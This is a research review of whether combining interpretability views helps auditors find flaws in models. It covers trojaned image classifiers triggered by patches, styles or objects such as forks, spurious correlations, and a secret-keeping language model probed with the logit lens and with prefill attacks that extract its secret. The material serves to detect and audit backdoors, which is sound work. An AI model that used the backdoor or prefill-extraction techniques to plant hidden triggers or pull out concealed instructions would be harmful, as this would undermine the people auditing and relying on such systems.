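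$$T_{\text{zoom}} = 15.5 + 4.5n \qquad T_{\text{windows}} = 29.0 + 0.7n$$

so windows should become faster at between three and four shapes.

The experiment, with 20 people, closely matched this. Zooming was faster with one or two shapes, neither method was reliably faster with three or four, and windows were faster with five or seven. The model did not predict the errors, most of which happened when people were zooming. In every recorded error, someone said that a group matched the sample when it didn't. With seven shapes, a person who can remember three at a time needs to look at the final group at least twice to be sure it matches, but people who zoomed averaged only 1.7 looks.

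Plumlee and Ware then tracked the eyes of ten more people using windows. They looked back and forth more often than someone who could remember only one shape at a time would need to. People apparently prefer looking again to remembering when a look takes almost no time, but when it takes five seconds, they try to remember more and stop checking too soon. An auditor who has to open heatmaps one at a time might likewise decide that they all highlight the same object before comparing them properly.

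Plumlee and Ware suggest adding a view if people need to compare more than two or three visual features and would otherwise take more than a second or two to move between them. Their windows showed different parts of the same scene, so this advice supports showing several heatmaps together but doesn't support adding a different kind of view. They also cite a 2002 experiment by Hornbæk and colleagues in which people preferred a zoomable display with an overview but worked faster without the overview.

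Jun, Landry and Salvendy (2013), in *Exploring the cognitive costs and benefits of using multiple-view visualisations*, compared showing views all at once with showing them one after another. Simultaneous views were more useful when people had to compare sets of objects, as Plumlee and Ware would expect. When people had to monitor events as they happened, both arrangements divided their attention, and the simultaneous display had design problems that the sequential one did not. An audit is much closer to comparison than to live monitoring, since the model doesn't change while the auditor examines it.

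### Two views against the best single view

*An Evaluation of Perceptually Complementary Views for Multivariate Data*, by Chang, Dwyer and Marriott, compared a pair of views with each view alone. This comparison matters most for auditing, and none of the experiments above made it. The two views were parallel coordinates and a scatterplot matrix, a grid of small scatterplots with one for each pair of variables. Both showed the same invented data, the ages and marks of 100 to 200 students. The combined display put the views side by side, and selecting a student in one highlighted that student in the other. One group of 21 people did three of the six tasks and a group of 30 did the other three, with nine people in both groups. Each person used all three displays and had 30 seconds for each question.

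| Task | Parallel coordinates | Scatterplot matrix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the student with the best average mark | 88% | 81% | 88% |
| Find the student who meets three conditions | 92% | 63% | 94% |
| Find the student whose average is closest to a given student's | 80% | 61% | 81% |
| Find the student who is far better at engineering than at anything else | 13% | 90% | 92% |
| Find the two most strongly correlated subjects | 65% | 93% | 84% |
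| Find the pair of variables with the clearest two clusters | Lowest | 97% | 98% |

On five tasks, people with both views were about as accurate as people with only the better view for that task. The exception was correlation, where adding parallel coordinates to the scatterplots lowered accuracy from 93% to 84%. Eye tracking showed that nobody relied on parallel coordinates alone, and about half the participants used only the scatterplots. Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra view distracted or confused people. The drop in accuracy supports the prediction that adding a weaker view can do harm even when people can still see the stronger one.

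The pair of views looks better when results are averaged across all six tasks. People were right 81% of the time with the scatterplot matrix, no more than 73% of the time with parallel coordinates, and just under 90% of the time with both. This is the expected pattern when each view is best for different tasks. Someone who always had the better single view for the task would also have averaged 90%, so the pair's advantage seems to come from letting people choose the right view. There was no sign that the two together revealed anything that neither could show alone.

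On the three tasks that suited the scatterplots, people who answered correctly also took 20 to 25% longer when they could choose between both views than when they had only the scatterplots. People who had already practised with each view separately tended to vary their strategy, while those who started with both views were more likely to keep switching between them. Auditors may therefore need to learn each view separately before they get much from a combined display.

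*Evaluating Perceptually Complementary Views for Network Exploration Tasks* (Chang, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on networks. The experiment compared a diagram of circles joined by lines with a grid in which each cell represents a possible connection. People with both views were more accurate on some tasks, but slower than people with only the faster view.

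Both views in these experiments showed the same data, so the second added no new information. It still helped people, because a pattern that is nearly invisible in one view can be obvious in another. The effect seems to be small when the two views are very similar. Chang and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Lanzenberger and colleagues compared a parallel coordinates plot, a circular version of it, and the two together. Lanzenberger and colleagues found few differences and claimed some benefit for the pair, so their study offers little support for the idea that adding a very similar view does harm.

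### More views, or better analysts?

Oh and colleagues studied what happens when people can open as many views as they like. They gave 44 science and engineering students a tool for exploring a table of data about cars. All the students could create linked parallel coordinates plots, scatterplots and scatterplot matrices. For 29 of them, the tool also had a button that duplicated an existing view with its filters and notes. The other 15 had to set up each new view from a menu, which took about four clicks.

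The students had to answer five questions:

1. Which cars have an unusual combination of power and weight?
2. How do the cars rank by power-to-weight ratio?
3. Which German car made between 1976 and 1979 is the most powerful?
4. In which year did Japanese manufacturers produce the most models?
5. How many models did German manufacturers produce in that year?

There was no time limit, and a session lasted 28 minutes on average. Students had about eight minutes of training and three practice questions, and they described their thinking aloud as they worked.

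| Measure | With duplication button (29 people) | Without it (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Views created | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| Correct answers | 75% | 61% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Times a view was frozen with the "pin" control | 12.1 | 4.9 |

The two groups took about the same time. The group with the button got 3.8 of the five questions right on average, and the other group got 3.1. The less accurate group was just as confident, which is another reason to score auditors on what they find rather than how sure they feel.

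Oh and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in accuracy (p = .04), but applying the test they used, Welch's t-test, to the means and standard deviations in their paper gives a p-value of about .11. A difference this large could easily be due to chance. The last question also depends on the answer to the one before it, so a student could lose two of the five marks through a single mistake.

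Even if the difference is real, it is an effect of the button and may not come from the extra views. Oh and colleagues decided who would have the button, although they don't say whether they did so at random. The students themselves decided how many views to open, and five of the 29 never used the button. Dividing the 14-point difference by the 6.8 extra views gives about two points per view, but this is a valid estimate of each view's effect only if the button affected accuracy solely through the number of views. The button also saved people from repeating their settings, and one participant said it helped them stay focused on the problem. The group with the button also received extra instructions.

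The number of views participants created correlated with their accuracy at r = .38, so it accounts statistically for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. A skilled or determined student might open more views and also get more answers right, even if the extra views didn't help. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation because participants could create as many views as they wanted. To measure the effect of the number of views, researchers would have to assign it, for example by giving people two, four or eight views at random.

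They also report a strong negative correlation (r = −.66) between the number of views and the time spent on each view. This follows almost automatically, because splitting a similar total time among more views leaves less time for each.

Both groups had the same three kinds of chart, and students without the button still made about two views per question, so the experiment didn't compare one view with several. The button made it easier to have more copies of a chart and filter each one differently. One student, for instance, began by filtering a single plot and looking up the results in a table, then opened 12 more plots and compared them directly. An auditor could similarly open one heatmap for each suspicious photograph, but that is different from adding another kind of view, such as a feature visualization or a cluster map.

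### Known questions and unknown flaws

The results on linking and memory probably carry over to auditing, because they concern how people move between displays and how much they remember as they do. Someone comparing a dozen heatmaps has the same limited visual memory as someone comparing groups of coloured shapes. A fair test of combined interpretability views should therefore link the views and keep the items being compared visible together. Otherwise, its results may reflect a poor layout rather than the value of combining the views.

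The accuracy results are harder to apply to interpretability views. If a scatterplot and a parallel coordinates plot of the same marks seem to conflict, the reader has misread one of them and can find the mistake by looking again. But if a heatmap highlights a fork and the feature visualization for "cicada" shows only an insect, either view may be misleading. Linking them would help an auditor notice the conflict sooner, but the auditor would still have to test the model itself to resolve it.

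The participants also knew what they were looking for. In the experiment with students' marks, people practised on three examples and saw the right answers before they searched for a correlation. This made it fairly easy to choose the right view, and that choice accounts for nearly all of the pair's advantage. An auditor who doesn't know whether the flaw is a trojan or a spurious correlation has much less to guide the choice. With the fork classifier, an auditor can easily test a suspicion about forks but has to think of forks first, which is hard.

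The tasks also gave participants little opportunity to conclude that nothing was wrong. One group of shapes always matched the sample, and there was always a most powerful German car. These experiments therefore can't show whether extra views would make auditors more likely to report flaws in a model that has none.

Of these researchers, Oh and colleagues came closest to measuring an auditor's main task when they counted the hypotheses that students voiced as they worked. Among the 26 students who talked enough to analyse, those with the duplication button voiced an average of 2.0 hypotheses and those without it 0.44. Here too, the students chose how many views to open. The researchers who did the counting watched screen recordings, so they could probably tell who had the button. They did not score whether the hypotheses were true. Four times as many hypotheses would help an auditor only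 if enough of them were right to justify the time spent testing the rest.

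## What each view finds on its own in controlled tests

A person with several views may think of more hypotheses, but the views can help them find the right one only if at least one view shows some sign of the flaw. Researchers have tested each kind of view separately on models with known flaws. The main tests on image models date from 2020 to 2023, so newer methods may do better. The logit lens test is from 2025.

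### Attribution maps

An attribution map should do best when the trigger is already in the photograph. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods under this condition, using the patch trojans in their benchmark. These trojans make a classifier give a wrong answer when a small image, such as a smiley face, appears in the photograph. The researchers pasted triggers into 100 photographs, made maps with each method, and measured, pixel by pixel, how closely the maps matched the triggers' true positions. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph without using the classifier.

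Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one region of the photograph at a time and records how much the output changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten, including gradient times input, did not. The methods that did better on average included five of the six that alter the input and measure the effect, but only one of the ten gradient methods. Saturation may be part of the reason, since a strong trojan could push the output so far that small changes to the patch no longer affect it.

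The test involved no people, and its measure is strict. A map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would score badly, even though it would show an auditor where to look. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so its success with patches may not extend to other flaws.

Even an accurate attribution map helps only if people act on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it correctly sorted 97% of sky and bamboo pictures with no animal in them. Most attribution methods highlighted the background.

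They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of map, and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on the background of the picture. Most testers noticed that the maps of the flawed model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

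The testers rated a model trained with wrong labels much more harshly, with a median of 1 or 2, but they mostly based this on its predictions. The maps would have been little use, because when Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled a training picture, its map looked much the same as when the label was correct, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

#### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

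In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied auditors who don't know what the flaw is and may not have a picture that shows it. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on one of three signals: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the signal to a picture made these models switch to the answer linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for models without the flaw.

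On pictures without the tag or stripes, attribution maps gave no reliable sign that the model was flawed. When the tag was present, the maps highlighted it for both flawed and sound models. On dog photographs, the similarity between the map and the tag's true position was 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed models, depending on the method, and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound models that ignored the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. None of the methods reliably handled the blurred background.

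Adebayo and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone in a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The explanations were an attribution map; TCAV, which estimates how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user has defined in advance; and a list of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. All participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model.

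| Median rating | Sound model, uninformed | Flawed model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the methods led uninformed people to reject the flawed models, but the maps may have had some effect. Uninformed people with maps rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, while people with only predictions rated them the same. Only the informed group with TCAV gave a rating below the middle of the scale, and TCAV requires the user to know which concept to test.

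A recommendation is also an indirect measure of what someone has found. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the 200 participants may therefore have spotted the signal and still given the model a 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about the methods, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

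#### A map that gives away the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested how much an ideal map could help. Its 42 participants, who had machine-learning experience, compared two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One was flawed because all the "bus or train" pictures in its training set showed cars, vans or trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then answered 15 questions, mostly about which classifier was more likely to be right about a new photograph.

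Some participants saw maps from either SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two popular methods. Others saw an "oracle" map, which Im and colleagues generated from simple rules so that the difference between the two classifiers' maps always indicated the correct answer. For each type of map, one group saw maps only in the examples and another also saw them during the test. A seventh group saw no maps.

| Maps | Accuracy, maps in examples only | Accuracy, maps throughout |
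|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Still, anyone who worked out the oracle's rules could have answered every question about the photographs correctly, but people who had the oracle throughout got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Their explanations of what the highlighting meant varied widely.

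The oracle may have helped people describe the flaw. Five of the 12 people who had it mentioned the mistakes with cars or other vehicles, compared with three of the 24 who had real maps and one of the six who had none. These descriptions matter more than the accuracy scores because an auditor's main job is to name the flaw. However, the numbers are tiny.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's answer. Blurring made no difference if the classifier had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times, although it would be weaker evidence if Im and colleagues chose the pattern after reading participants' responses. One person with GradCAM maps wrote instead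 that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The maps seem to have drawn people's attention to details and away from the classifier's answers.

Explanations can also make wrong answers look right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues showed nearly 1,000 people either heatmaps or matching patches from training pictures. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These were ordinary mistakes, not planted flaws, but a heatmap could mislead an auditor in the same way.

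### Feature visualization

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthesized images with real photographs that strongly activate the same unit. Participants studied one of the two sets, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The network was GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues also used for their combined interfaces.

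In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthesized images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% with neither. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found that experts did no better than other people. The researchers deliberately made the task easy by choosing new photographs from those that activated the unit most and least, so real use is probably harder.

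Predicting what activates a unit is only part of finding a flaw, but photographs are easy to display, and any test of feature visualization should include them. They could even expose the fork trojan. If one in 1,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs contains a fork, the classifier would label about ten of those roughly 33 photographs "cicada", and some of the ten might be among the photographs that most strongly activate the cicada output. If the collection contained no forks, only a synthesized image could reveal the trigger.

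Casper and colleagues tested feature visualization on planted trojans in their survey of nine synthesis methods, shown separately and together. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) covered more kinds of flaw but used no human participants. They compared 24 flawed image classifiers with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. For each of 50 ordinary photographs, they produced a visualization from every model and measured how different the flawed model's version looked. They counted a flaw as detected if the average difference was larger than for any normal model.

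Four of the five methods were attribution methods. The fifth, called a caricature, creates an image that activates a layer in the same pattern as a given photograph but more strongly, so it exaggerates whatever the layer responds to.

Every method detected most of the models whose flaws clearly lowered their overall accuracy or changed how they handled all pictures. An auditor could often find those with an ordinary accuracy test. The other 14 models had subtler flaws:

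| Models detected | Trojan (6 models) | Printed label (4 models) | Missing category (3 models) | Blurred faces (1 model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For the printed-label models, Denain and Steinhardt added the number of the correct category to the corner of some or all of the training pictures, which created a spurious correlation. For the next group, they removed every picture of one category, and for the group after that, they blurred people's faces. The contrast between caricatures and integrated gradients remained when they measured visual difference in two other ways.

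They also tested whether each method could pick out the pictures on which a flawed model misbehaves. For trojans, the results were nearly the reverse. Given one picture with the trigger and one without, integrated gradients ranked the triggered picture as more unusual at least 94% of the time. Caricatures mostly did so close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, except in the deepest layer. A caricature could therefore alert an auditor that a model has a trojan, and an attribution map could then help identify the trigger, once the auditor has some pictures that contain it.

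Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so failing them is stronger evidence than passing them. Half of their trojans involved altering 30 to 50% of the training pictures, compared with about one in 1,500 for the fork trojan. Auditors also rarely have a dozen normal copies of the model for comparison. A person may not notice a measurable difference between two images or be able to say what caused it.

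### Groups of images

Sixt and colleagues compared a very simple grouping view with two more advanced methods. They invented two cartoon animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, that differ in leg position. They arranged the training pictures so that colour and block shape also helped predict the animal, but background and posture did not. Participants, who had never seen the animals, had to judge whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

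One group saw the baseline, a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, rows of pictures in which the animal gradually changes so that the classifier's answer changes too. A third group saw "concepts", patterns in the network's activations that Sixt and colleagues found by matrix factorization. Each concept appeared as a set of example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

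Sixt and colleagues analysed answers from 192 of the 240 participants, excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

| Correct answers | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
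| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Overall, the difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. People shown concepts did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many of them expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. Highlighting a region also can't separate attributes that occupy the same place, such as an animal's colour and shape.

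The counterfactuals were best at revealing the colour bias, but they gave some people a false lead. They changed the background very slightly along with the animal, and these people concluded that the background was relevant. The grid rarely misled people about the background, but about four in ten of those who used it missed the colour bias.

Many participants missed the pattern because they expected every picture to fit it. When they saw both blue and red Peekies, they decided colour couldn't matter. Those who thought in terms of probability did better. An auditor of the fork classifier could make the same mistake after finding two forks with sensible labels.

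The grid displays a range of predictions, while slice discovery algorithms look only for groups of similar pictures on which a model makes many errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested two such algorithms, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They showed groups of pictures to 15 people, who wrote what kind of picture they thought the model had trouble with. The baseline was a random sample of the model's errors.

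Johnson and colleagues then checked all 180 hypotheses, which most earlier studies of these algorithms had not done. For each one, they found up to 40 pictures that matched the description and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the object in general. If someone wrote that the model missed stop signs in snow, for example, the hypothesis counted as correct only if the model was noticeably less accurate on snowy stop signs than on stop signs overall.

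People's hypotheses were more likely to be correct with either algorithm than with the random sample. But a group that looked coherent was not a reliable clue, because the number of pictures that fitted a person's description had no significant association with whether the hypothesis was correct. For example, a model might miss a few snowy stop signs because they are partly hidden, but detect other snowy stop signs well. People also often drew different conclusions from the same group. A second view, such as an attribution map, might help to decide between these conclusions, but the experiment didn't test this.

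The errors in this study occurred naturally, so nobody had a complete list of them, and the results can't show what share of the model's flaws people missed. Like other clustering views, these algorithms work only if the auditor's collection contains correctly labeled pictures on which the model fails.

### The logit lens

Cywiński and colleagues tested whether the logit lens helps an auditor recover a secret from a language model. Each auditor was a language model smaller than the one it examined. It received one exchange between a user and the secret-keeping model, and the words that the logit lens ranked highest in a middle layer. It had one guess if the secret was a word or the user's gender, and five if it was an encoded instruction, such as a command to reply in Polish. The baseline auditor received only the exchange.

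In ordinary conversations, the logit lens increased the auditors' success in most settings. To check that the secret caused the improvement, Cywiński and colleagues also gave auditors words from the same layer of the original model, before they trained the secret into it. These words usually made no difference or lowered success by misleading the auditor, so an uninformative view can do harm even when the auditor is a machine. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

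When the user asked for the secret directly, the logit lens still helped with gender and encoded instructions, but no method helped much with secret words. The model can refuse to answer without using the word internally, which leaves nothing for the logit lens to find. An earlier draft reported much better results for secret words, but the training had left artificial traces in the models.

Prefill attacks, which don't use any view of the model's internals, did better. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. On direct questions, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and encoded instructions. A combination of views that beats the best single view may therefore still do worse than a prefill attack.

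Cywiński and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features that can each have a short description. Lists of words worked better than these descriptions, probably because a word is more direct evidence of a specific secret. They worried that up to 200 descriptions at once might be too much for a small auditor, so they split the task into stages for two of the three kinds of model.

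At least one experiment, the PatchLens study, had people use a version of the logit lens, but it didn't test whether they could find flaws.

### Do the views miss different flaws?

| View | What it caught | What it missed | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Spurious backgrounds and tags visible in the picture; all four printed-label models, with integrated gradients | Background blur, wrong training labels, missing categories, blurred faces; five of six trojans, with integrated gradients and no trigger in the pictures | Image comparison; people with maps often stayed unsure |
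| Caricatures | All six trojans | Three of four printed-label models, missing categories, blurred faces | Image comparison |
| Grid sorted by output | Leg position and block shape | Colour, for 41% of people | People |
| Concept groups | Nothing reliably | Leg position, colour and block shape, for most people | People |
| Groups of errors | Some natural errors, more than a random sample revealed | Unknown, without a full list of errors | People |
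| Logit lens | Secrets the model was using, in most settings | Secret words when the model refused to answer | Language models |

The best evidence that views complement each other comes from Denain and Steinhardt. Caricatures alone detected seven of the 14 models with subtle flaws, more than any other method. Integrated gradients detected the three printed-label models that caricatures missed, bringing the total to ten. The other three attribution methods detected none of the remaining four.

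The three extra detections come with a higher risk of false alarms. If a thirteenth normal model were as likely as any of the others to look the most unusual, each method would wrongly flag it about 8% of the time, and using two methods could raise the risk to as high as 15%. Denain and Steinhardt's results also suggest that the particular method matters more than the category of view. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both produce attribution maps, but one detected four trojans and the other detected only one.

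The gain looks smaller in the study by Sixt and colleagues. If people could always use the better of the grid and the counterfactuals for each attribute, they would be right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for counterfactuals alone. They would also need to know which view to believe when the two disagreed about the background.

These differences are large enough to justify testing combinations, at least for auditors who don't know whether they are looking for a trojan or a spurious correlation. But the studies used different models, flaws and scoring methods, so the table can't show how often a cluster map would help an auditor who had failed with a heatmap. The gain of three models also assumes that the auditor notices every measurable difference, but Im and colleagues found that people often misread even a map designed to reveal the answer.

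## The direct test: nine visualization methods shown together

Testing whether people can use several views at once requires giving some people one view each and others the whole set. Casper and colleagues did this in a survey of 1,000 people, using nine methods that produce images meant to reveal a trojan's trigger.

### Twelve trojans in one network

The fork trojan is one of twelve in the benchmark, all in the same ResNet50. Four are patch trojans, such as the smiley face. Another four are style trojans, triggered by a texture covering the whole photograph, such as jaguar fur or jellybeans. The last four are natural-feature trojans, triggered by forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts.

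Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph. The other half each work only on photographs of one category. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but shouldn't change its label for a ladle. Patch trojans succeed on 92 to 98% of suitable photographs, style trojans on 82 to 100%, and natural-feature trojans on 31 to 43%. These rates poorly predicted which triggers people could identify.

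### How the methods make their images

Each method starts from the wrong answer a trojan produces ("cicada" for the fork trojan) and searches for images that push the network towards that answer.

Four of the nine methods are versions of feature visualization. Two synthesize an image for the cicada output itself, and the other two synthesize images for the ten units in the preceding layer that raise the cicada score most. In each pair, one version builds the image out of waves (a Fourier representation) and the other generates it with a small neural network, so the two constrain the image differently.

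Two methods search directly for a trigger. TABOR looks for a pattern that changes the network's answer when it covers part of a photograph, and it penalizes large patterns because its inventors were looking for triggers only a few pixels wide. The adversarial patch method starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the patch changes the network's answer on many photographs, wherever it is placed.

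The remaining three rely on an image generator, a second network that draws lifelike pictures. RFLA-Perturb (RFLA stands for "robust feature-level adversaries") adjusts the generator's internal activations until the patch it draws makes the classifier label an image "cicada". RFLA-Gen retrains the generator so that it can draw a range of such patches. SNAFUE makes patches much as RFLA-Perturb does, then searches 265,457 photographs for ones that produce similar activations in the classifier. It drops those the classifier already associates with cicadas, pastes the best 300 of the rest into other pictures, and keeps the ten that raise the cicada score most.

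People who use SNAFUE therefore see real photographs. SNAFUE is also the only one of the nine methods that, like a clustering view, uses information about which inputs the model treats as similar.

### What people saw and chose

Casper and colleagues produced 100 images with each method for each trojan and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the images from a different method. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods, or 90 per trojan. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), an earlier draft of the same paper, confirms that total. Nobody could take more than one survey, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

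Participants chose which of eight options the images resembled. For the fork trojan, the options were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Trigger | Type | RFLA-Perturb | All nine methods | Best single method for this trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | 62% | 70% | 97% (feature visualization) |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93% | 73% | 93% (RFLA-Perturb) |
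| Green star | Patch | 37% | 55% | 73% (feature visualization) |
| Strawberry | Patch | 10% | 35% | 69% (RFLA-Gen) |
| Jaguar | Style | 1% | 12% | 35% (feature visualization) |
| Elephant skin | Style | 16% | 4% | 43% (RFLA-Gen) |
| Jellybeans | Style | 6% | 7% | 45% (TABOR) |
| Wood grain | Style | 26% | 7% | 26% (RFLA-Perturb) |
| Fork | Natural feature | 98% | 88% | 98% (RFLA-Perturb) |
| Apple | Natural feature | 61% | 94% | 97% (SNAFUE) |
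| Sandwich | Natural feature | 99% | 96% | 100% (RFLA-Gen) |
| Donut | Natural feature | 61% | 45% | 86% (RFLA-Gen) |
| Average | | 47% | 49% | 72% |

The combination had the highest average, at 49%. RFLA-Perturb, the best single method, averaged 47%, which is 1.3 points lower before rounding. RFLA-Gen averaged 42%, SNAFUE 39%, and the best version of feature visualization 37%. The other five methods averaged between 12% and 30%.

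For every trigger, at least one individual method beat the combination, but the combination did best on average because it was consistent. Among the ten surveys, it ranked third or tied for third on seven of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, and fourth on the other. RFLA-Perturb beat the combination on six of the twelve triggers and lost on the other six.

No method reliably revealed the four style trojans. TABOR scored 45% for jellybeans, but its images are close to random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. People shown all nine methods together did no better than chance on any of the four.

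In 25 of the 108 pairings of a single method with a trigger, 4% of people or fewer chose the right option. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. RFLA-Gen's images for the fork trojan, for example, led 99% of people to a wrong answer. The people who saw all nine methods had to disregard images like these to find the useful ones.

### How precise the survey is

With 100 people in each group, the standard error of one score is at most 5 points. The difference between two groups on a single trojan therefore has a 95% margin of error of up to $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 5$, or about 14 points.

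The average over twelve trojans is more precise, but how much more depends on how alike one person's answers are. If $\rho$ is the typical correlation between a person's results on two different trojans, the margin for the difference between two averages is at most about

$$13.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 11\rho}{12}} \text{ points}$$

If a person's answers are unrelated to each other ($\rho = 0$), each person provides twelve separate pieces of evidence and the margin is 4 points. If everyone got all the questions right or all of them wrong ($\rho = 1$), the extra questions would add nothing and the margin would stay at 14 points. A correlation of 0.1 gives a margin of about 6 points. Casper and colleagues don't report the correlation, but it doesn't affect the main result, because the 1.3-point gap is well inside even the narrowest margin. They also say that the combination's lead was not statistically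 significant.

These margins account only for chance differences in who took part. The gap between the combination and RFLA-Perturb also varies by trojan, from 33 points ahead for the combination (apple) to 20 points behind (clownfish). If the twelve trojans are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the combination could truly be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 13 points better. With differences this variable, researchers would need roughly 100 trojans for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 5 points. All twelve trojans are also in one network, so the survey can't show how much results vary between models.

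The survey is precise enough to show that the combination beats a typical method. Individually, the nine methods average 29%, which is 20 points lower than the combination. Someone who didn't know which method to trust would have done much better using all nine than picking one at random.

The comparison with RFLA-Perturb is also slightly unfair to the combination, because RFLA-Perturb is the best single method only in hindsight. One way to correct for this is to pick the method that did best on eleven of the trojans, take its score on the twelfth, and repeat this for each trojan. The average then falls from 47% to 33%. This figure is fragile, because the whole drop comes from the clownfish and the fork. When either one is left out, RFLA-Gen does best on the remaining eleven, but it scored only 10% on the clownfish and 1% on the fork.

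### Does this support a toolbox?

Casper and colleagues conclude that researchers should build a toolbox of methods rather than look for a "silver bullet", because different methods succeed on different trojans in ways that are hard to predict. The scores support this: six of the nine methods did best on at least one trojan, and even two closely related methods, RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen, performed very differently on the fork trojan.

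This is good evidence that the methods are complementary, but weaker evidence for showing them all at once. Someone who always had the best method for each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers would have been right 89% of the time, though that figure is slightly inflated because it takes the highest of nine scores for each trigger. People who saw all nine methods, including those same images, were right 70% of the time. The gap is clearest for the donut trigger, which 86% of people identified from RFLA-Gen's ten images alone, but only 45% identified when those ten came with 80 others. Chang and colleagues found a similar but smaller loss when they added parallel coordinates to a scatterplot matrix.

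However, people seem to have had some ability to pick out the images worth trusting, rather than giving every image equal weight. On each of the eight triggers, the combination scored at least 13 points above the average of the nine methods. An interface that helped people pick out those images might recover part of the lost 19 points.

It is also unclear how much of the combination's success comes from variety. The tenth group saw nine times as many images as any other, and Casper and colleagues don't report how long people took. Showing another group 90 images from RFLA-Perturb alone would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity, and the researchers had already generated 100 for each trojan. Showing a group ten images drawn from several methods would also have been useful, and would have kept the viewing time equal.

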